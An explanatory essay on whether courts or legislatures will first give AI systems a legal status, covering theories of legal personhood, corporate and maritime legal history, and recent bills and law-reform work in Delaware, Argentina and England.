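# Will courts or legislatures be first to give AI a legal status?

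## What would count as a legal status for AI

A legal status for artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule that defines what an AI system is in law: a person, an agent, a product, the driver of a car, or expressly not a person. Courts, legislatures and government agencies can all make such rules. For now, the law by default treats an AI system as an object that people own and are responsible for. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that AI systems were classified as objects wherever the law had ruled on the question.

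This default can change. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) writes that "most legal systems presently could confer personality on AI, but none must." Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks they should all refrain. Any of the three institutions could therefore go first. But lawyers, journalists and politicians use "status" and "personhood" for quite different changes, and a court might make one of those changes years before a legislature makes another.

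### A bundle that comes apart

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or bear duties in one's own name. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, argues that, like ownership, it is a bundle of separable parts. The passive parts, which require nothing of the holder, include protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing (the right to bring a particular claim before a court). The active parts include the power to make contracts without a representative and responsibility for crimes and civil wrongs. A newborn has only the passive parts. She can own a house, and a guardian can sue in her name, but nobody can prosecute her.

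A company has some of the legal rights and duties of a human being, but not all of them. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, lists what companies can typically do: sue and be sued, make contracts, borrow, own property and be guilty of crimes. They cannot marry or vote. Even in the United States, which has arguably given companies more constitutional protection than any other country, they have no right against self-incrimination. In Chesterman's account, an entity either is or is not a legal person, but the rights and duties that come with that status lie on a spectrum.

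If companies can have some of the rights and duties of a legal person without the rest, software could too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, proposes this and gives "sanctionability without suffrage" as one possible combination. An AI agent would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register, so that others could find it and hold it to its obligations. It would not need a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

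In practice, though, some rights and duties need to be assigned together. Chesterman points out that a defendant can pay damages only if it can own something. If an AI system had duties but no property, a victim could win a lawsuit against it and still receive no compensation. A legislature that wanted only to let people sue AI systems might therefore have to let those systems own property too.

On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds one right or duty is a legal person, and on some versions the mere capacity to hold one is enough. This test is easy to apply but gives odd results. Animal-welfare laws arguably give cows rights, yet few lawyers would call a cow a legal person. Kurki's own theory avoids this by requiring a large share of the elements that make up legal personhood, though he admits that this leaves the border fuzzy. A fuzzy border is acceptable in legal theory,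 but a forecast needs a clear one because somebody eventually has to decide whether it came true.

### Natural and juristic persons

Western law has two main kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings. Juristic persons (also called juridical, artificial or fictional persons) are non-human entities, chiefly companies, that the law treats as persons for some purposes. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note that tradition credits this division to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on church law described how a monastery could have rights as a *persona ficta*, a made person. Its rights differed in kind from those of a human being because a monastery has no soul.

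Alexander and colleagues describe the modern distinction between juristic persons, whom the law creates, and natural persons, whom it recognises. A company ceases to be a person when a legislature abolishes it, but a human being remains a person even if a government refuses her identity papers. The state can block her access to rights, but it "cannot unmake personhood", in the words of *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026).

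There are two separate arguments for AI personhood. One is that it would be convenient, because victims need someone to sue and traders need someone to contract with. The other is based on what the system is. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose both kinds of personhood for AI, hold that a claim to the natural kind would require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. Leibo and colleagues would rather drop the contrast, which they regard as "a relic of the search for essences".

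A forecaster does not have to choose between the two arguments, but accepting each one would require something different of an institution. Lawmakers can create a juristic person because it seems useful, much as they create a new type of company. Before recognising an AI system as a natural person, an institution must find that the system has the relevant trait, and there is no agreed test for that.

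### Arguing over one right or over all of them

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, divide the scholarly debate by how many rights and duties are at stake. On the view they call singularist, holding one right or duty is enough for personhood, so people argue about particular ones, such as whether a program can hold a copyright or whether a system that could suffer should be protected from mistreatment. On the cluster view, personhood means having a large set of legal roles, so people argue about whether AI should have something close to the set that adults or companies have.

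Novelli and colleagues claim that the debate over AI's legal status moves toward whole clusters of rights in periods of optimism and commercial success, and back toward narrow ones in periods of doubt.

The history that Novelli and colleagues give fits their theory only loosely. In 1981 Timothy Butler asked a narrow question, whether a computer could be an author under copyright law. Yet within four years Marshal Willick was asking a very broad one, whether computers could be persons under the US Constitution. Lawrence Solum's 1992 essay, the field's founding text, asked both a narrow question, whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and a broad one, whether it could claim constitutional rights. In the 2000s machine learning made scholars more hopeful, and their topics became more concrete, with papers on contracts, taxes and crimes, which looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts.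 Novelli and colleagues also based their account on a reading of the literature and Google Scholar searches, so the swing they describe is an interpretation that nobody has measured.

Politics seems to affect scholarship on AI personhood at least as much as mood does. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause. The Commission did not adopt the idea, but publications on AI personhood increased from 2018, and citations of Solum's essay roughly doubled. Much of the new work opposed broad personhood.

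Narrow and broad forms of AI personhood were both under debate in 2026. Claudio Zucca's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood purely as a separate pool of assets with limited liability, a very small part of the bundle of rights and duties that personhood can include. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* concerns a much broader form, natural personhood for future systems. Growing excitement about AI is therefore poor evidence that broad personhood is close, and a headline about "AI personhood" may refer to either form.

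### Three routes to a status

A legal status for AI could come from litigation, legislation or administrative practice. Litigation needs no political majority. When someone brings a claim, a judge has to answer it, though only as far as the dispute requires. A legislature can act without waiting for a dispute and can cover every AI system. Administrative practice is less visible. An agency may rule on an application, a registry may accept or refuse a filing, or officials may publish guidance on how they read existing law.

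Officials sometimes signal a view long before they decide anything. GovTech reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. A remark like that doesn't settle the question, but a registrar who refused a filing on the same ground would be making law in a small way.

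The routes overlap because statutes give agencies their powers, and courts interpret statutes and review agency decisions. Judges also rely on statutes when they decide who is a legal person. Novelli and colleagues cite Nadia Banteka's study of US cases on artificial entities, in which the most frequent condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, since the right to sue is one of the rights that personhood gives.

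The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), mixes all three routes. It would create a trial programme for companies that an AI agent manages. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide who may take part. The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, and disputes over the companies' dealings would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. The draft exempts the committee's decisions from review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which would weaken the courts' usual check on agencies.

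If such a company opened for business, the legislature would count as first under a workable rule that credits the institution whose act supplied the new legal answer, not those that apply it afterwards. But if an agency ruled that software could be a "driver" under an old statute written with humans in mind, the agency would count as first.

### Four outcomes, and how to tell that each has happened

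The broad definition of legal status covers at least four outcomes that a forecast has to distinguish. Each needs a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

1. Denial of personhood: a statute, final judgment or binding agency rule expressly provides that AI systems are not, or cannot be, legal persons.
2. Functional status: a statute, final judgment or published agency act (a ruling, registration or official interpretation) treats an AI system itself as filling one legal role that otherwise belongs to a person, such as driver, outside the management of companies.
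3. Company shell run by AI: a statute, final judgment or registry decision expressly allows an AI system, and no human manager, to run the affairs of a company or similar entity, which remains the legal person.
4. Personhood of the AI system itself: a statute, final judgment or binding agency decision gives an AI system the enforceable capacity to do at least one of these in its own name: own property, make contracts, sue, or owe damages.

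For all four, the act must come from a national, state or provincial institution and must be in force. A judgment is final when no appeal can undo it. Bills do not count. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill would meet the criterion for denial only once it took effect. The Delaware company bill was still a draft and had not been introduced as of 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

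A denial of legal status counts only if it concerns personhood itself. Since April 2026, a Delaware act has barred any nonhuman entity, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act does not count because it bars AI from two professions without deciding whether AI can be a legal person.

Programs already make binding trades and contracts, and US statutes on electronic transactions uphold the results, but this falls just short of functional status. Chesterman explains that the law treats the program as an extension of its user, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The user is the contracting party throughout, so the program doesn't fill a role that belongs to a person.

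People most often blur the line between a company shell and personhood for the AI system itself. In May 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina sent the Senate a bill to create a new category of AI-operated business (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). A story by the news agency EFE, published in ABC Color as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), reported that the bill gives legal personality to artificial intelligence. But the legal person the bill would create is the company, not the AI system, and the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). A company still counts as a company shell if humans own or represent it, so long as the software manages it.

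Delaware's plan invites the same confusion. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write of giving an autonomous system "a recognizable legal identity", but in their description the company, not the system, sues, answers lawsuits and holds property. The draft bill counts an AI agent as a "person" only where the word refers to the company's manager. The agent itself would own nothing and could not sue, so passing the bill would create a new type of company without settling whether AI systems can be legal persons.

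That last outcome needs the word "enforceable" to exclude cases like Sophia, a robot that Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017. Novelli and colleagues call this the only formal conferral of personhood on an AI so far, and a largely symbolic one. If it counted, the question of who would be first would have been settled in 2017.

An *in rem* action, which is a lawsuit against a thing such as a ship rather than against its owner, does not count either. Leibo and colleagues see the arrest of ships as a model for AI personhood. Alexander and colleagues answer that such actions exist to reach absent or unknown owners, and that the Supreme Court case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* gave the casks no standing. Their reading suits a resolution criterion better, because otherwise seizing a server could count as creating a legal person.

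A different institution can be first for each outcome. In a hypothetical country, a registrar lets software manage a company in 2028, a court holds in a final judgment in 2031 that no AI system can be a legal person, and parliament overrides the judgment in 2040 by letting some systems own property. The registrar was first to let AI operate through a company, the court was first to deny personhood, and parliament was first to grant it. The registrar's decision and the judgment could both stand from 2031 to 2040, since a ban on AI persons does not by itself stop an AI system from running a company.

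## The case for legislatures: how corporations got their status

The case for legislatures going first is strongest for personhood of the AI system itself. Suppose a court ruled that a trading program could own the money in its account. The developer's creditors, who had no part in the lawsuit, could no longer seize that money. Someone the program later harmed might have to sue the program itself and rely on the account holding enough to pay them. A judge hears only the two sides of one dispute, but creating a new kind of person also affects people outside it. On this view, the change needs a public rule, announced in advance and backed by a register, which only a legislature can supply.

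Property law has a similar principle. Two people can put almost any promise into a contract, but most legal systems do not let them invent a new type of property right, because strangers would then have to respect it.

Judges have often described corporations in a way that fits this view. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Chesterman links the remark to the fiction and concession theories, on which a corporation is a person only because a legal system made it one. The rival realist theory holds that a group can exist as a real entity before it has legal status. A judge who accepted that theory could claim to be recognising a person rather than creating one.

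Chesterman supports only part of the case for legislatures. In his 2026 chapter, he writes that recognition "remains in the gift of the state", and that legislatures could create a new form of juristic person if AI systems became too independent for existing liability rules to work. But the state includes courts, and one option he lists is a statute that reserves personality for human beings and their institutions, to "prevent judicial drift". Such a statute would be unnecessary if courts could not act before legislatures.

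### Why a contract is not enough

The argument about third parties comes mainly from two American law professors, Hansmann and Kraakman. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), they asked what company law provides that people could not arrange by contract. They considered the essential rule to be the one that protects a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors, which lawyers now call entity shielding. They considered limited liability, the reverse rule that a company's creditors cannot pursue the shareholders' own property, secondary. The weaker form of entity shielding gives the firm's creditors the first claim on its assets. The stronger form also prevents an owner's creditors from forcing the firm to break up and sell what it has.

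Suppose a baker has ovens and stock worth £100,000 and owns nothing else. She owes £80,000 to a flour supplier and £120,000 to a bank for a personal loan, and she cannot pay. If she runs the bakery in her own name, the two creditors have equal claims on everything she owns. Her assets cover half of her debts, so the supplier recovers £40,000 and the bank £60,000.

Now suppose a company owns the bakery and owes the £80,000. The supplier collects first and recovers the full amount. The bank can take only the remaining £20,000, which belongs to the baker as shareholder. Entity shielding has moved £40,000 from the bank to the supplier without the bank's agreement.

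To arrange this herself, the baker would have had to promise the supplier that all her personal lenders, past and future, would agree to be paid after him. Existing lenders would want payment for agreeing. The supplier would have to trust her to get future lenders to agree, and if she broke her promise, he could sue only her, and by then she would be bankrupt. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that she would be most tempted to break it when she was close to insolvency, which is also when it mattered most, because she would need new loans and could hardly get them from lenders who had to be paid after the supplier.

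The problem is much worse with ten owners, because the supplier would have to watch ten people's private debts, and an owner who broke the promise would bear only part of the damage to the firm's credit. Company law replaces all these agreements with one compulsory rule. It also makes it simple to sort assets and creditors by name. The firm's assets are those it holds in its own name, and its creditors are those who dealt with it in that name.

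Hansmann and Kraakman expect lenders as a group to gain from this, because each can watch the business it understands. In their example, a firm that owns both hotels and oil wells puts each business into its own company, so a merchant who sells linen to the hotels doesn't need to follow the price of oil. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) describes the theory's "unrivaled supremacy" among scholars of business law.

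The theory applies most directly to an AI system that has owners, as a company has shareholders, because the owners' creditors would want its assets. An AI system without owners would have no such creditors, but its first assets would probably come from its developer, whose creditors would lose their claim on them. In both cases, a private agreement between the developer and its customers would not be enough to keep the assets from these creditors.

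All of this shows that a legal rule is necessary, but not yet that a legislature has to make it. When Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a world without organisational law, they remove "statutory and decisional law" together, and decisional law is the law that judges make.

### From charters to a register

The Crown, rather than a court or legislature, created England's first business corporations. Merchants asked it for a charter, as the founders of the East India Company did in 1600. Parliament later incorporated canal companies and other ventures by individual acts. Each charter or act was a separate favour, slow and expensive to obtain, and established companies could lobby against a newcomer.

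By 1720 promoters in London were selling shares in many companies that had no charter. Parliament responded with the Bubble Act, which made it unlawful to act as a corporation or issue transferable shares without authority from the Crown or Parliament. The South Sea Company, whose own shares were rising fast, backed the measure, probably to keep investors' money away from its rivals. So when demand for a new kind of legal person first became strong, Parliament prohibited it, and did not lift the prohibition until 1825.

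American states moved faster. New York's act of 1811 let five or more people form a manufacturing corporation by filing a certificate with the secretary of state. The act covered only certain trades, such as textiles, glass and metals, and capped a company's capital at $100,000 and its life at twenty years. New York passed this general statute about four years after the trade embargo of 1807 cut off British goods and made local manufacturing urgent.

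*Dartmouth College* came eight years later. New Hampshire's legislature had tried to take control of the college by rewriting its royal charter of 1769. The Supreme Court called a corporation a creature of law, but it held that the charter was a contract, which the US Constitution forbade the state to impair, so the college was protected from the legislature. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted later. A legislature that created AI persons would be wise to reserve a similar power, since withdrawing a status can be harder than granting it.

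Britain passed its general statute, the Joint Stock Companies Act, in 1844. It let a company become a legal person by registering, without a charter or an act of its own, and required new partnerships of more than 25 members to register. Shareholders remained liable for the company's debts until the Limited Liability Act of 1855. This sequence fits the view of Hansmann and Kraakman, who treat the separate pool of assets as essential and limited liability as an extra. They also cite California, where corporations operated from 1849 to 1931 even though each shareholder owed a share of any debt the company could not pay.

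The courts still had to decide how far to treat a company as a person separate from its owner. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, turned his business into a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, while his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, the trial judge and the Court of Appeal both held Salomon responsible for its debts because they considered the company merely Salomon under another name. The House of Lords disagreed in *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), holding that the company was a separate person because it had met the conditions in the Companies Act of 1862. The act required seven members but did not require all of them to have a real interest in the business.

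Britain passed a general incorporation statute in 1844, and its courts settled what incorporation meant 53 years later. The statute took 124 years if demand for it began with the unchartered companies of 1720, or 19 years if demand began with the repeal of the Bubble Act in 1825. New York took about four years to pass its own. These intervals vary too much to give a forecaster a timetable for AI. The order of events, with the statute before the court ruling, is more informative, but only if companies could not have managed without the statutes.

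### Companies that had no statute

For more than a century, many English businesses managed without a charter. They used a deed of settlement, a long contract that all the members signed. Trustees held the property, directors ran the business, and members could sell their shares. The Sun Fire Office, which opened in London in 1710, insured buildings on this basis for well over a century. Fire insurers also obtained a form of limited liability by stating in their policies that customers could claim only against the company's funds.

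These companies relied on legal tools that judges had made. The Court of Chancery, not Parliament, developed the trust. It also produced a basic form of entity shielding. By 1715, in *Ex parte Crowder*, the Lord Chancellor was giving a partnership's creditors the first claim on the partnership's assets. Hansmann and Kraakman count an ordinary partnership as a legal entity, though a weak one, because a partner's personal creditors can generally force it to break up. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) credits both courts and legislatures with extending legal status to guilds, charitable trusts and corporations.

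So a legislature is not the only possible source of the rule, but companies still wanted a statute because the deed of settlement had weaknesses. It bound only people who had signed it or dealt with the company on its terms. A supplier or an injured passer-by who had done neither could sue the members personally. The company could not sue in its own name, so a lawsuit might have to list every member. Some companies paid for a private act of Parliament that let an officer sue on behalf of all the members.

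Judges disagreed about whether these companies were lawful. In *Duvergier v. Fellows* (1828) a court treated a company with freely transferable shares as illegal at common law, but in *Garrard v. Hardey* (1843) another court upheld one. The 1844 act made the dispute much less important by giving new companies a lawful way to form.

A statute could also create the administrative systems that made separate assets workable. According to Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, in *Evolution of Organizations*, entity shielding is costly to establish because owners and creditors must be able to distinguish the firm's assets from the owners' and enforce the separation. Registers and published accounts help them do both. A judge who declares a pool of assets separate can't easily set up and fund an office to record who controls it.

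Workarounds also slow the legislative route. Businesses that could get most of what they wanted from a deed of settlement had less reason to press Parliament for a new law. Existing company forms, such as the American limited liability company (LLC), may reduce the pressure for AI personhood in the same way.

### What courts added afterwards

Once corporations existed, American courts gave them constitutional rights that no legislature had voted to give them. The best-known step came in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute partly over the value of fences beside a railway line. Before the lawyers began their argument, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. The Court decided the case on other grounds, but its reporter printed the remark in his summary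 at the head of the case, and later courts treated it as settled law.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on what corporations could spend on political speech independently of candidates. Congress had passed those limits, so the Court expanded corporations' rights against the legislature's wishes.

Historically, legislatures have tended to create corporations and courts to expand their legal status. But the Crown and the Court of Chancery created early or partial versions, and legislatures have sometimes expanded that status. In Britain, for example, judges held companies responsible for crimes only where the offender was the company's "directing mind and will". A 2023 act made companies responsible for some economic crimes committed by senior managers as well. Still, no court created the full modern company, with its own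 assets, the ability to sue and be sued in its own name, and limited liability against everyone.

The pattern suggests that a legislature will be first to grant personhood to an AI system itself, probably with a narrow set of rights and duties. Judges in AI cases have so far tended to leave the question to legislatures, which points the same way. The pattern is much less useful for predicting functional status, because a court could count software as the "driver" of a car without creating a pool of assets or taking anything away from an owner's creditors. It is also little help in predicting denial of personhood, which a court can declare simply by rejecting a claim.

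Courts also may not enlarge an AI system's rights as they did a corporation's. The majority in *Citizens United* defended corporate speech partly by describing corporations as associations of citizens. Chesterman likewise stresses that corporations are groups of human beings, whose decisions people can trace to directors and shareholders. An AI system has no members whose rights a court could protect. Judges might still enlarge its rights for other reasons, such as fairness to those who trade with it. But they would need a new argument, so the first statute might remain narrow for a long time.

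### What law reformers are preparing

If legislatures go first, the early signs should appear in the bodies that draft proposals for them. In England and Wales the main one is the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law and recommends changes to Parliament. Its 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, ends with a short section on whether AI systems should have legal personality. The commission calls granting it a "potentially radical option".

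The commission considered legal personality for AI because many of the problems it had found, especially the difficulty of identifying someone responsible for harm, arise partly because an AI system is not a legal person. Legal personality could fill that gap. It could also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and perhaps give AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. But the commission warned that developers might use AI persons as "liability shields", and that it would be complicated to let a system hold enough money to pay its victims.

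The design questions in the paper closely resemble those Parliament faced in 1844. One is which systems would qualify. A spam filter seems an unlikely candidate, and the commission mentions autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible tests for more advanced systems. Another is whether each system would need an owner, and whether that owner would have limited liability. In return for limited liability, a British company must register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file annual accounts. The commission thought that AI systems with owners would probably need to make similar disclosures.

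The paper made no proposals. The commission was not convinced that any system of the time was advanced enough to be a person, but it expected the option to receive more attention as the technology improved. The ten new projects it announced in September 2025 include product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, but not AI personality (Whittaker, 2025, *Future Law Reform*).

The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposals, which opened for consultation on 8 October 2026, would treat AI as a thing by including software and AI systems in the legal definition of a "product". The commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027. An act along these lines would give AI a legal status in the broad sense, but it would not meet the criterion for denial of personhood, because treating AI as a product for compensation purposes leaves open whether it could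 also be a person. But it would weaken the main practical argument for AI persons by giving some victims a company to sue.

A second British body has challenged that argument directly. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary by the technology-law society SCL, the taskforce concluded that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and cannot owe duties or incur liability. It also concluded that contract, negligence and other existing rules can deal with most cases, usually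 by making a careless user or developer pay.

The statement is not law, so it does not count as a denial of personhood. It may still influence the courts, since Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce accepted that some problems remain. Whittaker, who advised on the statement, names highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions as the hardest cases in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026), and adds that the gap in product liability for pure software may need legislation. If the taskforce is right about the rest, Parliament has little reason to create AI persons to help victims, and the case for doing so would have to come from commerce or from the interests of the systems themselves.

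The European Union, the United States and China are also reluctant to give AI formal personhood, according to Baeyaert. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Argentina's bill on AI-operated companies goes further than the Law Commission's discussion of personality, but it would create only a company shell.

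## The case for courts: how ships came to answer for themselves

A legislature can leave a hard question unresolved for decades, as Parliament did with companies that had no charter, but a judge must rule on a proper claim even if no statute covers the facts. Lawsuits over a new technology also tend to start as soon as it injures people or costs them money, which may be long before politicians agree on a bill. On this view, courts will decide the legal status of AI systems first, and their rulings will stand until a legislature changes the law.

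In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal trial judge in New York, argues that legislators consider issues in the abstract, while judges will have evidence that somebody is suffering harm or is about to. She imagines a hearing on whether an AI system has rights, a question the judge "will have to decide." One side argues that the system is aware and can experience cruelty, and that companies, which exist only on paper, already have more rights than it does. The other side replies that companies have rights because they are economically useful, and that personhood is otherwise for human beings.

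Solum's 1992 essay asks whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and whether it could have constitutional rights, and both questions could end up in court. Courts supervise trustees, so if a will named an AI system as trustee and an heir objected, a judge would have to decide whether the appointment was valid. A judge would also have to rule on a claim that an AI system has constitutional rights. Precedents about companies might not help much. Alexander and colleagues quote Solum on the idea that corporations are "reducible to relations between the persons who own stock in them" and manage them. A judge who accepts this can treat a company's rights as shorthand for the rights of human beings, but that is harder to do with software that acts on nobody's instructions.

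### Harm first, protection later

Forrest expects the cases to arrive in stages, starting with harm that AI systems cause. Ordinary negligence law can deal with most of these by identifying the careless designer or user. The harder cases are those where a system's behaviour drifts from its original purpose, or where it does something neither its designer nor its user wanted. An employee who goes beyond what a company authorised may have to pay personally, but there is no such employee here. Forrest thinks courts will probably hold the person or company closest in the chain of causation liable, on the theory that they accepted the risk. She would also hold them liable, at least at first, for a system that knew what it was doing, because its makers could foresee that it might act on its own. The law would therefore still treat the AI system as an object in these cases.

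Claims to protect AI systems would come later. Forrest mainly suggests basing them on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which covers any "person". An AI system could not hire a lawyer, but a court might appoint a guardian *ad litem*, who ordinarily represents a child or an incapacitated adult in a lawsuit. Putting the system inside an LLC would also get the case into court, but any remedy would then belong to the company.

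She expects these plaintiffs to ask for an order recognising the system's status, not for money. A judge would then decide without a jury, and appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact. The technology might be obsolete before the case reached the Supreme Court, which could give trial rulings unusual weight. But obsolescence could also end the dispute before an appeal court reviewed the ruling, and American appeal courts often set aside rulings when that happens. A ruling that was set aside would not meet the criterion for personhood, which requires a final judgment.

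Forrest concedes that legislation "solidified" the personhood of companies and rivers, but she sees nothing to stop a court from going first with AI. On her reading, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, helps the case for AI personhood because it let states decide when personhood begins without requiring any level of awareness. She thinks it also hurts that case because it showed that the Court was reluctant to extend constitutional protection to anyone new.

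By June 2026 Forrest was more cautious. In a podcast, *The Personhood Predicament*, she and Caravello described personhood as "a legal tool". Forrest said that granting it to AI would be premature, but that there was no need to ban it forever. She preferred to wait and see how courts dealt with the first lawsuits that try to hold developers accountable through their companies.

The general argument for courts is incomplete, because a judge has to decide the dispute but can often do so without deciding what an AI system is. She can make a developer pay, or dismiss a claim because the plaintiff used the wrong procedure. The argument therefore needs examples of judges who gave a thing a legal status because the ordinary rules produced a result they could not accept, and ships are the obvious place to look for them.

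### How to sue a ship

In December 1807 Congress banned ships from leaving American ports for foreign ones, and in January 1808 it made any ship that broke the ban forfeit to the government. On 19 January the schooner *Little Charles* left North Carolina with corn and barrel staves, supposedly for Charleston. By the end of March it was in Norfolk, Virginia, with West Indian goods on board, and its master had sworn to customs officials that he had loaded them in Antigua.

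The case that followed, *United States v. The Little Charles*, went through the usual steps of an *in rem* action. Officers first seized the schooner, which gave the court jurisdiction. The government's lawyer filed a complaint naming the ship and describing its offence. In such a case, the court gives public notice so that anyone with an interest in the ship can come forward. An owner who does so appears as a claimant to the property, not as the accused.

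The owner, Charles Grice, wanted to use his schooner in the meantime. The court had it valued at $1,800 and released it once Grice and Warren Ashley had signed a bond for $1,900. If a court rules against a ship it still holds, it can order a sale and pay the winning side from the proceeds. Alexander and colleagues point out that the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the ship, not only those who came to court.

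An action like this is not brought against the human offender. The Supreme Court relied on this point as early as 1796, in *United States v. La Vengeance*, when the government wanted to confiscate a French vessel for exporting arms. The Court held that no jury was necessary because the process was against the ship.

In the case of the *Little Charles*, the trial judge threw out the master's sworn statement, the only proof of the trip to Antigua, and dismissed the case. Chief Justice John Marshall reversed him on appeal in 1818. Marshall accepted that a master's confession might be poor evidence if the owner were prosecuted, but this case was against the ship, for "an offence committed by the vessel". He wrote that wood, iron and sails cannot break the law, but the crew puts them in motion and the master speaks for the ship, so the master's report counted as the ship's own. The Circuit Court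 declared the schooner forfeit ten years after its release, and later enforced the bond against Ashley.

Treating the ship as the offender thus helped decide which evidence counted. But Marshall also reasoned that the owner had chosen the master as his agent for reporting the ship to customs, so the master's report was evidence against the owner's property whether or not the ship was treated as the offender.

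The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). The brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, carrying a cannon. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, fired on several ships for no clear reason, and his men took money from a Portuguese one. The owners' lawyer suggested that Nunez was close to madness. When the brig reached Brazil, the crew told the American consul, and a US warship seized the brig.

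The government accepted that the owners had known nothing about this, but the owners still lost the brig. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treated the ship as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because nothing else would reliably suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. The owners kept the cargo, because the piracy act of 1819 did not mention cargo and Story found no wider rule that required its forfeiture.

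### When the ship was liable and its owner was not

In both cases the ship was forfeit even if its owner had done nothing wrong, but the government was enforcing a statute. The clearest example of judges acting without a statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *The China* (1868). On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China*, leaving New York for Liverpool, ran into the brig *Kentucky* off Sandy Hook and sank it. A licensed pilot was giving the orders and the crew obeyed him. New York law required foreign ships to take such a pilot, or at least to pay for one, and the first pilot to offer had a right to the job. The accident was entirely the pilot's fault.

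The *China*'s owners argued that nobody should pay for the mistakes of a man the law had forced on them. English courts agreed and released the ship as well as the owner. American judges had disagreed. A Pennsylvania court had released a ship on this ground in *Smith v. The Creole*, but Justice Robert Grier took the opposite view when the dispute came before him in 1853.

The Supreme Court held the *China* liable. It said the collision immediately gave the *Kentucky*'s owners a maritime lien, a right to be paid from the value of the *China* even if she later changed owners. If they could sue only the pilot, the Court reasoned, their remedy would often be "a mere delusion", because a pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship.

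A later case shows how much this mattered. In December 1892 the French liner *La Bretagne*, also under a compulsory pilot, struck a pier in New York harbour and did more than $13,000 of damage. Admiralty courts could not then hear claims for damage to something on land, so the pier's owner sued the shipping company under common law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901), holding that it was not responsible for the pilot because he was not its agent.

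If the liner had instead done $13,000 of damage to a barge, the barge's owner could have had the liner arrested and recovered the money from it. The pilot would have been just as careless and the company just as blameless, so only the right to proceed against the ship would have decided who bore the loss. American courts continued to distinguish between a ship's liability and its owner's. In a later case published by Justia, the trial court held the ship *Ilice* and its compulsory pilot liable for half the cost of damage to a bridge in California, but gave judgment for the ship's owner.

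In practice, the shipowner pays when the court sells the ship, but only up to the ship's value. If a collision does $60,000 of damage and the ship is worth $50,000, a blameless owner loses $50,000 and the victim cannot pursue the owner's other property. The Supreme Court traced this arrangement to the commercial customs of the Middle Ages, under which the victim could claim only against the ship but was paid before the owner's other creditors.

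That comes close to what company law does with a separate pool of assets, and it weakens the argument that only a legislature can make rules that bind strangers. A maritime lien binds buyers and lenders who had no part in the lawsuit, and judges in the United States enforced it without waiting for a general statute. But those judges were drawing on centuries of custom, so ship buyers and lenders knew about the risk. People who lend money to AI developers have no such custom from which to learn of a similar risk.

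### An idol with a guardian

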